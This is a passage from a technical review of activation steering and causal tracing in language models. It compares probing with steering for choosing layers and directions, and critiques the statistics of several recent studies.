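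The two gains are too close to rank the layers. Wang and Koehn had only 100 validation questions per language, and they chose the best of 26 strengths for each layer and language on those same questions. One of the 26 strengths was zero, so no layer could show a loss. Even on the larger test set, the 95% confidence interval for the layer-47 gain is 8.1 to 14.5 points.

The gain at layer 47 also has a simpler explanation than better use of the language. Wang and Koehn edit only the last prompt token and score the answer by comparing the next-token scores for "A" and "B". After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. Let w_A and w_B be the rows of the output matrix for the two letters, g the final gain, and u = g ⊙ (w_A − w_B). The difference between the scores is then

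score_A − score_B = u · (h + α·v) / RMS(h + α·v)

The denominator is always positive, so the model chooses A whenever

u · h > −α · (u · v)

For a given language, α and v are the same for every question, and so is the right-hand side. The edit can therefore only move the threshold between A and B, and every answer it changes must change in the same direction, for example from A to B.

This could still produce a large gain if the unsteered model picks one letter too often. An accuracy of 54.5% on two-option questions is compatible with that bias. If so, adding a constant to the score for "A", tuned on the same validation questions, should give about the same improvement without any language features.

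One of Wang and Koehn's controls can't test this explanation. It multiplies the activation by a constant, and the final normalisation removes that constant, so accuracy can't change except through rounding. A random-direction control with tuned strengths would be more informative, because many random vectors would also shift the threshold.

At layer 6, the edit passes through 41 more blocks, so the equation doesn't apply. The gain there may come from better processing of the question or from the same shift between letters. Correcting some answers from A to B and others from B to A would be evidence of more than a shifted threshold. Until someone checks this, the result is weak evidence that very early and very late layers are generally good places to steer.

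### An edit that fades

An edit's effect can also be clear at its own layer and disappear before the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the emotions in short stories and steered it with the weights of linear probes. Steering at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes detected the added happiness just after an edit at layer 8, but not a few layers later. When Bigelow and colleagues made the edit at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect persisted to the output.

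They attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers correct for the edit. The block equations make this precise. If ŵ is the probe direction scaled to length 1 and Δ_j is the resulting change in the output of later sublayer j, the total change in the stream at layer m is

α·ŵ + Σ_j Δ_j

Self-repair in the strict sense requires the later sublayers to write something close to −α along ŵ.

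The fading could also have a different cause. The probe at layer m has its own weights w_m and registers a change of

w_m · (α·ŵ + Σ_j Δ_j)

If w_m is nearly perpendicular to ŵ, this can be close to zero even though the added vector is still in the stream. Alternatively, the model may make little use of the probe direction. A result from Bigelow and colleagues favours this second explanation, because steering at a single layer was effective when they used mean differences instead of probe weights. The fading is therefore not a general property of single-layer edits. However, later layers could also cancel a probe direction more readily than a mean difference, which would explain the same result.

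A direct test would record the output of every later sublayer with and without the edit and add up the changes along ŵ. A sum near −α would confirm that the model removes the edit. A simpler first step is to calculate α · (w_m · ŵ), the change expected at the later probe if the sublayers did not respond to the edit. If this number is already small, self-repair is not needed to explain a small change at that probe. Repeating the test with random vectors would show whether the model corrects this direction in particular or dampens most disturbances.

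### One layer or several

The edit at layers 7 to 14 also adds much more to the stream. If a researcher adds vectors of length α at K layers and every pair has cosine c, the total added vector has length

α · √(K + K·(K − 1)·c)

For eight layers this is 2.8α if the vectors are perpendicular, 6α if c = 0.5 and 8α if they all point the same way, ignoring how the sublayers respond to the edits. Comparing one layer with eight at equal α therefore changes the total strength as well as the number of layers. Bigelow and colleagues' result is compatible with a benefit from repeating the edit, but a single edit several times as strong might have worked too.

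If a researcher adds the full mean-difference vectors at both layer 9 and layer 10, their shared content enters the stream twice, because the layer 10 vector already includes most of the layer 9 vector. Adding only the difference between the two vectors at layer 10 would avoid this.

Spreading an edit over several layers may help because each step is smaller, so the first sublayers receive inputs closer to normal, and because a repeated edit can restore a direction that the model has partly cancelled. By the last edited layer, however, the activations may have turned as far as they would under a single strong edit. The fairest way to compare single-layer and multi-layer edits is to adjust their strengths until both cause the same change on unrelated text, then measure which changes the target behaviour more. The comparison also needs random vectors at the same set of layers as a control.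 If one layer does as well, it is the better choice because it leaves fewer settings to tune.

The best set of layers may also vary between inputs. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) ranks layers separately for each prompt and edits several of them, whereas contrastive activation addition uses one layer per behaviour. Some other methods score the layers in advance to avoid a full sweep. All of these methods need the same control for total steering strength.

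### Strength, prompts and judges

A well-controlled sweep shows that adding a given vector at a given layer changes a behaviour, for the strengths and prompts tested. It does not show where the model computes the concept, because the added vector stays in the residual stream and the best layer may be the last one before the sublayers that use it.

The usable strength depends on how much damage is acceptable. Raj chose the layer by behaviour alone, then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit. The 56 cases covered increases and decreases in seven behaviours across four models. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 cases had no usable strength above zero. With a limit of three points, 55 cases had a usable strength, but only 40 of these still showed the effect and stayed within the limit on new data. Some failures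 may reflect statistical uncertainty, because Raj requires the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. Another layer with a smaller effect might have passed more often, but a sweep that measures side effects only after choosing the layer can't find it.

The measured side effects also depend on which tests are used. With the three-point limit, the selected edits lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by an average of 10.2 points, though the change was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Neither test was used to select the edits.

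Multiple-choice results don't always hold for free text. For three behaviours, Raj used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade written answers on a scale from 0 to 4, with steering at the settings selected under the three-point limit.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

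Only sycophancy followed the intended order. Hallucination increased slightly whichever direction Raj steered in, which looks more like general damage than control of the behaviour. In Llama 3.1, some steered answers never ended, a failure that A/B questions can't reveal because the model only picks a letter. A layer chosen on A/B questions therefore also needs testing on the kind of text the model will write.

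The judge adds its own errors, and Raj did not compare its grades with human ones. Panickssery and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, checked a sample by hand and found good agreement. Ye and colleagues also checked a sample, then repeated all the scoring with a judge from another model family, and the main ranking of source texts did not change. Rescoring can show whether the best layer depends on the judge, and it takes little extra work because the answers already exist.

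## Direct comparisons of reading and steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate, because probing every layer takes much less compute than generating and scoring steered text at each one. Studies that measure probing and steering in the same model suggest that probe accuracy can rule out the earliest layers but differs little among the later ones, where the effect of steering can vary severalfold. Steering can also fail at a good layer because the direction is poor.

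### Emotion in three multimodal models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares reading and steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. Its main dataset has 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions and three kinds of input.

For probing, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens, trained a linear probe on audio or images, and tested it on text. Their best probing layer is therefore the one where a probe transfers best from audio or images to text. A probe trained on text might work best at a different layer.

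For steering, they computed the mean difference between emotional and neutral samples at each layer, removed its overlap with the two directions in which activations vary most, and scaled it to length 1. They added this vector at 12% of the local norm while the model generated text. They measured the steering effect as the change in the probability that a separate classifier assigned to the target emotion.

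| Model | Layers | Best probing layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count probing and steering as separate if their correlation across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. No model met the correlation criterion, so the claim of separation depends on the distance between peaks. That is the weaker test, because the peak of a flat curve can move by many layers when accuracy changes only slightly. The correlations were also positive, so layers with better probes tended to be better for steering.

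Wang and colleagues conclude from three models that the best steering depth is stable across architectures, while the best probing depth varies. Three models are a small sample for this conclusion. If steering peaks fell at random depths, three of them would lie within a band as narrow as 48% to 74% of depth about 17% of the time. The MiniCPM peak is also doubtful, because steering that model at four layers at once raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. In Raj's sweep, the best layers for Llama 2 were at 35% to 42% of depth, below the band.

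### The 26-fold figure

In the paper's best-known result, steering was about 26 times as strong in the middle-to-late layers as at the best probing layer. This result comes from an experiment on joy in Qwen2.5-Omni with 30 prompts.

| Layers edited | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
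| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 0.549 to 0.021 is 26, but it compares four edits with one. Each edit has the same strength relative to the local norm, so the four together add roughly two to four times as much, depending on how similar their directions are. Moving a single edit from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131, and going from layer 18 to all four layers adds another 0.397, three quarters of the total difference. This suggests that the number of layers matters more than their position, though Wang and colleagues argue the opposite. Separating the effect of number from that of total strength would require a comparison they don't include, a single edit at layer 18 with two to four times the strength.

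The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. Even if 0.549 were exact, the interval for layer 27 would be consistent with any ratio from about 4 upwards. The same problem affects the sevenfold ratio between layers 18 and 27. The difference between those two layers, 0.131, is easier to interpret. If the two measurements were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.32. Both conditions used the same prompts, so a paired comparison might be more precise.

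A larger sweep in the same paper gives better support. It covered all 28 layers one at a time, with 20 prompts and five random seeds for each of three emotions. Joy again peaked at layer 18, with a gain of 0.194, and the effect was near zero in the first six and last three layers. The peaks for anger (0.079 at layer 17) and sadness (0.040 at layer 20) are so small that picking the best of 28 layers could explain part of them. The sweep also seems to lack a random control at each layer, since the emotion directions account for all 16,800 generations the paper reports.

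In Qwen2.5-Omni, these joy vectors work better around layer 18 than at the last layer, where the cross-modal probe was best. How much better is uncertain, partly because the experiment didn't equalise side effects. The four-layer edit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39, and a single-layer edit probably disturbed the model less. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.5 graded the four-layer edit on a larger set of 150 prompts, joy rose by 0.246.

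### Steering before the model settles on a word

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the cause. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion ranked in the tens of thousands up to layer 22, then jumped to the top of the vocabulary at layer 23. The probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, and steering worked best around layer 19. They infer that steering is most effective after the representation of an emotion has stabilized but before the output word is determined, so an edit at layer 27 would be too late.

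The order of events fits this account, but the test was lenient. The steering peak was predicted to lie within four layers of the jump, and it was exactly four layers away. The other two predictions were that the probe would level off before the jump and that it would level off after the jump, so one of them was almost certain to be right.

The account itself is also open to doubt. An edit after the last layer acts directly on the token scores, so a vector aligned with the output weights of joyful words should still have worked. The null result shows that this vector was not aligned with them strongly enough. This may be because it is an average over all input tokens, where late activations probably reflect the next word more than the mood of the input. Wang and colleagues say that their random-direction control rules out a difference in direction quality, but a poor direction would also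 do no better than a random one.

They also propose a formula in which the effect at layer L depends on probe accuracy and on the number of layers left:

effect(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) · max(0, L_max − L − m)

Here θ is the minimum useful accuracy, L_max is the index of the last layer, and m is the minimum number of layers that must follow. The formula predicts the steering peak exactly in Qwen, but is off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. Wang and colleagues fit θ and m separately for each model. Even a wrong formula can come close when two parameters are adjusted to match one peak, so the failure in MiniCPM is more informative than the two successes.

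The Qwen result suggests an easy improvement to choosing a layer by probe accuracy, which is to take the earliest layer with accuracy close to the peak. In Qwen that was layer 20, and steering there worked much better than steering at the peak. The same rule would have failed in MiniCPM, where the probe peaked at layer 10.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Wang and colleagues compute a new vector at every layer, so their sweep changes the layer and the direction together. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) separates the two by varying the direction at a fixed layer. It tests truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a relative depth of about 0.44.

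Their directions form a continuous family with a probe at one end and the mean difference at the other. A good probe direction w puts the averages of the two classes far apart relative to the spread inside each class. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ_W the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximises

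J(w) = (w · Δμ)² / (wᵀ Σ_W w)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_W w ∝ Δμ, and therefore

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

With fewer examples than coordinates, Σ_W has no inverse. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix I solves this and produces the whole family:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

When λ is small, w_λ puts little weight on coordinates that vary a lot within each class. As λ grows, λI outweighs Σ_W, the inverse approaches a multiple of I, and the direction of w_λ approaches that of Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

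A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the ends can be. Suppose the class means differ by Δμ = (4, 2), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances 16 and 1. Then τ = 8.5. If both classes are normally distributed, the AUROC of a direction w is Φ(w · Δμ / √(2 wᵀ Σ_W w)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| λ | Direction before scaling | Angle from Δμ | AUROC |
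|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, 8) | 56° | 0.94 |
| τ | (0.78, 1) | 26° | 0.87 |
| infinite (mean difference) | (2, 1) | 0° | 0.81 |

The discriminant gives almost no weight to the first coordinate. The classes differ more on that coordinate on average, but they also overlap a great deal, so the second coordinate indicates the class more reliably.

The discriminant can be the wrong direction for steering. Adding Δμ to an activation moves it by (4, 2), the full difference between the class means. An edit of equal length along the discriminant moves it by (0.6, 4.4). This barely changes the first coordinate and moves the second more than twice as far as the class means differ there. If later sublayers respond mainly to the first coordinate, the discriminant edit will have little effect on the behaviour, even though it makes a probe along the discriminant very confident.

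But if later sublayers used only the second coordinate, the discriminant would be the better steering direction. The covariance of the activations doesn't show how the model uses them, so finding the better direction requires an experiment.

### A fixed side-effect budget

Directions of equal length also disturb the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare steering effects at the same side effect K, which keeps a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbs the model more. K is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the edit, measured after 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

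The budget, κ₀, is the value of K that the mean difference produces at 10% of the activation's norm. For Gemma they use 1%, because its activations have such large norms that 10% would cause about 100 times the side effect. They then steer with each direction at six strengths and estimate its effect at K = κ₀.

For small edits, K grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolate the effect along √K. Suppose one strength gives K = 0.001 and an effect of 0.2, and doubling it gives K = 0.004 and an effect of 0.4. At a budget of K = 0.00225, √K is halfway between its values at those two strengths, so the estimated effect is 0.3.

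Directions near the discriminant disturb neutral text less than the mean difference Δμ does, so edits along them can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the same budget. But these directions have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, so even the stronger edits move the activation less far along Δμ.

K covers only the next token after neutral sentences, so it can miss damage that builds up over a long answer or appears only on the task itself. The budgets are also very small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats at the main layer. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at budgets from κ₀/4 to 4κ₀, and the best steering direction always had λ of at least 3τ.

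### Which directions steer best

For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer, on questions from TruthfulQA. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones, when the prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The ranges in the table include every tested λ whose result is within one standard error of the best.

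| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, as a share of the mean difference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% |

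Steering always worked best with a larger λ than probing did. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, yet it steered about as well as any other direction in the family. A mean difference that scores poorly as a probe can therefore still work as a steering vector.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. However, the probe data were long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts were short and had an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ then had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect on sentiment. Steering still worked best at a larger λ in all six combinations of model and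 concept.

They repeated the comparison at ten depths. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The 60 results are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and the texts are the same. Some also come from layers where no direction had much effect on truthfulness. Still, the result holds in every model and for both concepts at the depths where steering works.

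The probes in this study are computed from a formula. A trained logistic regression can find a somewhat different direction, especially when there are fewer examples than coordinates, so the conclusion about ordinary probe weights is indirect.

### The same comparison at ten depths

The sweep over depths also shows how well probing predicts the best steering layer when the mean difference is the steering vector at every depth. The next table covers six of the ten depths for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gives the AUROC of the best direction in the family at each layer.

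| Layer (relative depth) | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.13) | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 (0.31) | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 (0.44) | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 (0.50) | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 20 (0.63) | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 (0.88) | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

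For truthfulness, layers 10 and 20 have almost the same AUROC, but steering at layer 10 has seven times the effect of steering at layer 20. For sentiment, steering at layer 20 has more than three times the effect of steering at layer 10. The AUROC curves for the two concepts have nearly the same shape but the steering curves don't, so no single ranking of layers by probe accuracy could correctly rank their steering effects for both concepts.

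The other models show the same contrast. The effect on truthfulness peaked at layer 14 of 32 in Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, but was much weaker in the upper layers of both. The effect on sentiment kept rising to the last tested layer in Qwen. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 24 and declined only moderately after that.

Each layer has its own budget, which complicates comparisons between layers. For truthfulness in Llama, κ₀ rises from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. A tighter budget therefore doesn't explain the decline in the upper layers, where steering achieved less while causing more side effects. If the budget for sentiment grew in the same way, that growth could explain part of the increase with depth.

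The difference between the two measures of success probably also explains some of the contrast. A late edit can change the odds between sixteen fixed words by acting directly on their token scores. True and false answers have no such fixed vocabulary, so raising the same tokens every time can't reliably favour the true ones. The late effect on sentiment is also evidence against the idea that edits near the end of a model generally come too late.

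Sadeghi and Becker chose the relative depth of 0.44 before running the sweep. The AUROC at that depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model, averaged over three concepts: truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model can answer a question. This supports the depth for probing but gives little evidence about steering, because the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the depth upwards.

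Even so, choosing the layer by probe accuracy would have kept most of the steering effect. Across the six combinations of model and concept, steering with the mean difference at the layer with the highest AUROC had between 68% and 94% of its effect at the best steering layer. These percentages are not adjusted for the differences in budget. They are also more favourable than Wang and colleagues' result for layer 27, perhaps because the probes here use the same kind of input as the steering experiment and peak near the middle of the model.

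### A test in speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, ran a similar comparison in the speech recognition models Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. They trained probes for a speaker's sex or gender, age and accent at every layer of each model's audio encoder. They then shifted the activations of groups with higher error rates towards those of groups with lower error rates and measured the word error rate. For selected settings, they also correlated probe accuracy with the best reduction in errors across layers.

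| Model and attribute | Vector | Rank correlation | Best probing position | Best steering position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex or gender | mean difference | 0.004 | 9 | 23 |
| Whisper, sex or gender | probe weights | −0.29 | – | – |
| HuBERT, age | mean difference | 0.64 | 13 | 12 |

In a second speech dataset, the correlation for age in HuBERT was 0.51 with probe weights. Bourrel and colleagues conclude that probes can narrow the search in some settings but don't give a general rule for choosing a layer.

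The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points. That left little for steering to improve, so the ranking of layers may be mostly noise. For age in HuBERT, where the correlation was high, the gap was 9.87 points. The correlations would differ in this way if small effects hid a real relationship, but two settings can't establish that they did.

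Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings, and none reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 points. They had chosen these settings after exploratory sweeps and did not systematically test random or shuffled directions, so some of these small gains may be due to selection.

This experiment also sets a stricter test for an edit than most steering studies do, because shifting a speaker's apparent age or accent reduces errors only if that property causes them. In Wav2Vec2, an edit along probe weights raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate did not improve, going from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the final layer, nearly all of the shift had disappeared from the probe's output.

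### How far a reading score can narrow the search

A score that uses the steering direction itself may be more useful than the accuracy of the best probe. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project the training activations onto the mean difference and compute

d′ = |difference between the class averages| / pooled standard deviation within the classes

Hundia and colleagues calculated d′ along the mean difference for every layer from 10 to 31 in three text models, then compared it with how well steering at each layer changed five behaviours on multiple-choice questions. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Testing the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best on validation data raised this to 97%, and took 15 steered runs instead of the 110 needed to test every layer.

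For free-text answers, the top three layers gave a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the vectors came from. The method is therefore unlikely to work only because multiple-choice answers are single letters.

Some failures don't show in the medians. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the top layer raised accuracy on hallucination from 36% to 48%, while the best layer reached 80%. On sycophancy, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%. Hundia and colleagues also left out the first ten layers and did not include a fixed middle layer among their selection strategies, so part of the 83% may reflect how well an ordinary middle layer would have done. Each behaviour had 50 test questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 2 points.

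The method used to read a layer matters as much as its accuracy. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma-2-2B towards particular one-token answers to prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". For sequences such as the days of the week, a small neural network could recover the answer from layer 5 with 91% accuracy. But steering with a mean difference had no effect in the middle layer for any of the five kinds of question tested. It worked only in late layers, where the logit lens also began to show the answer.

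Across layers, the accuracy of the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect. Both increase with depth, and after Billa corrected for this, the correlation over all five kinds of question was 0.51. The test itself partly produces this correlation, because the logit lens measures alignment with the output weights, and an edit in a late layer changes the probability of a single token largely through that alignment. The result may not apply to truthfulness, for which steering in late layers hardly worked.

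A probe sweep can therefore rule out layers whose accuracy is clearly below the rest. Among the remaining layers, it is safer to test steering at several well-spaced ones than only at the one with the highest probe score. In Llama, the probe sweep for truthfulness would exclude layer 4 but keep layers 10 to 28, and only a steering test would show that the upper half of that range is nearly useless for steering.

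### A wrong layer or a wrong direction

When an edit fails, the result alone doesn't show whether the layer or the direction was at fault. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness in Llama include both kinds of failure. At layer 14, the mean difference changed the answer margin by 0.33 nats, while a direction close to the best probe changed it by 0.07, so the weak result there came from the direction. The mean difference changed the margin by only about 0.07 nats at layer 20, which points to the layer as the cause.

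If steering with probe weights fails, the first thing to try is the mean difference at the same layer, with its strength set to cause the same side effect as the probe weights did. If that works, the layer was not the problem. The short-story study by Bigelow and colleagues is a likely example. They chose layer 9 because probes for all their concepts were close to their best accuracy there, but single-layer steering worked only with mean differences, not with probe weights.

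If the mean difference fails too, the layer is the most likely cause, but the vector may still be poor because of the texts or tokens used to compute it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a useful test would be to add the layer-18 joy vector at layer 27, scaled to the same share of the norm. If that worked, it would show that the layer-27 vector was the problem. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may represent joy along a different direction by layer 27.

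Training a vector is a stronger test of whether a layer can be steered, since it doesn't assume that a mean difference gives the right direction. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors worked even at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though largely by changing the first word of the answer. So another vector may work at a layer where every mean difference fails, but the researcher then has to check whether it changes the intended concept or only the wording.

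## Causal tracing and the choice of where to edit

A probe shows only that information is present at a layer. Causal tracing, also known as activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. It has been a poor guide to which layer to edit when changing facts in a model's weights. There is better evidence that it helps in choosing attention heads for steering, mainly when the steering vector is a mean difference.

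### Three runs of the same model

The method needs a clean prompt that the model completes correctly and a corrupted version without the key information. It then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of the clean prompt's answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, at a chosen layer, site and token, with the saved one. All later computation proceeds as usual.

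The result is often given as the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

recovery = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

In this example, we corrupt the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" by replacing the Space Needle with a landmark in another city. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration and assume a 48-layer model.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Recovery |
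|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | – |
| Corrupted | 0.02 | – |
| Patch at last subject token, layer 15 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Patch at last subject token, layer 40 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Patch at last prompt token, layer 15 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Patch at last prompt token, layer 40 | 0.81 | 90% |

In this example, the information about Seattle is at the subject token at layer 15 and has moved to the end of the prompt by layer 40. Patching the residual stream at every token at once would be uninformative because the later layers would receive exactly the clean activations, so recovery would be 100% at any layer.

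Patching is closely related to steering. Replacing the corrupted activation with the clean one is the same as adding their difference to the corrupted one, and a mean-difference steering vector is the average of these differences over many pairs of prompts.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced 1,000 facts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the subject's token embeddings, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring it at the last prompt token also had a strong effect, but only in late layers, as expected so close to the output.

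Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They tested this with a method for editing weights called ROME. Let k* be the MLP inner activation at the last subject token and W the MLP's last linear map. ROME searches for an MLP output v* that makes the model give a new answer, then changes W so that it maps k* to v*:

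W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The matrix C comes from inner activations on ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to v* − Wk*. For any inner activation k, the edit changes the MLP output by

Λ · ((C⁻¹k*) · k)

ROME therefore works like a steering vector at the MLP output, with a strength that depends on how closely the current activation matches the edited subject.

On a standard set of questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after these edits. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate is weak evidence that tracing had found a special place to edit. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

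### Tracing and editing on 652 facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where tracing finds it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect, applied ROME at nine layers one at a time, and scored every edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

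rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all nine layers, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% doesn't mean that the layer needs careful tuning. An edit at the subject token in the last layer can't affect the end of the prompt, because no attention sublayer follows it. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably comes from this one layer. Almost all other edits succeeded, so tracing had little variation left to explain.

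Other experiments by Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection. They tried three more editing methods and four more goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noised prompt, the same input that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing picked out.

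These results concern differences between individual facts. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects and editing success both peak in roughly the early-to-middle layers. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. Someone who steers with one vector at one layer for all prompts needs the average curve more than each prompt's peak. But similar peaks in the two average curves are weak evidence for tracing, because a researcher who picked a layer somewhat before the middle without tracing would have done about as well.

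### Why a trace can miss good places to edit

Let f(x) be the model's preference for the desired answer when the activation at a site is x. The two methods measure different things:

tracing effect = f(x + Δ) − f(x), with Δ = x_clean − x_corrupted

best editing effect = max over δ of f(x + δ) − f(x)

Here δ can be any change that the editing method allows. Tracing tests only Δ, the difference that the original information makes to this activation, while an editing method searches for the change that works best. If Δ is among the allowed changes, a large tracing effect means that some edit works at that site for that input. Even if the tracing effect is small, a different vector may still work. Tracing also starts from the corrupted prompt, while an edit has to work on the normal one.

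Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 each add 1 unit to the score for "Seattle", and a researcher wants the model to answer "Paris". An edit at layer 3 or layer 12 that adds 8 units to the score for "Paris" outweighs their combined 5 units, as long as attention still copies the edit's effect to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing would point to layers 5 to 9, but editing would also work outside them. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

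In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B's answers to TruthfulQA more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads by probe accuracy, as in Inference-Time Intervention. With mean differences as steering vectors, editing these heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16.

Wang and Veitch then trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers. With this training, edits at random heads often did as well as edits at the probe-selected heads, and nearly as well as edits that weren't restricted to particular heads. When they trained edits at 24 random single heads, five were about as effective, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The trained edits had more freedom than a fixed vector because their strength could vary from token to token, but the comparison still suggests that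 the choice of site matters more for mean differences than for trained edits.

### Later tests on facts

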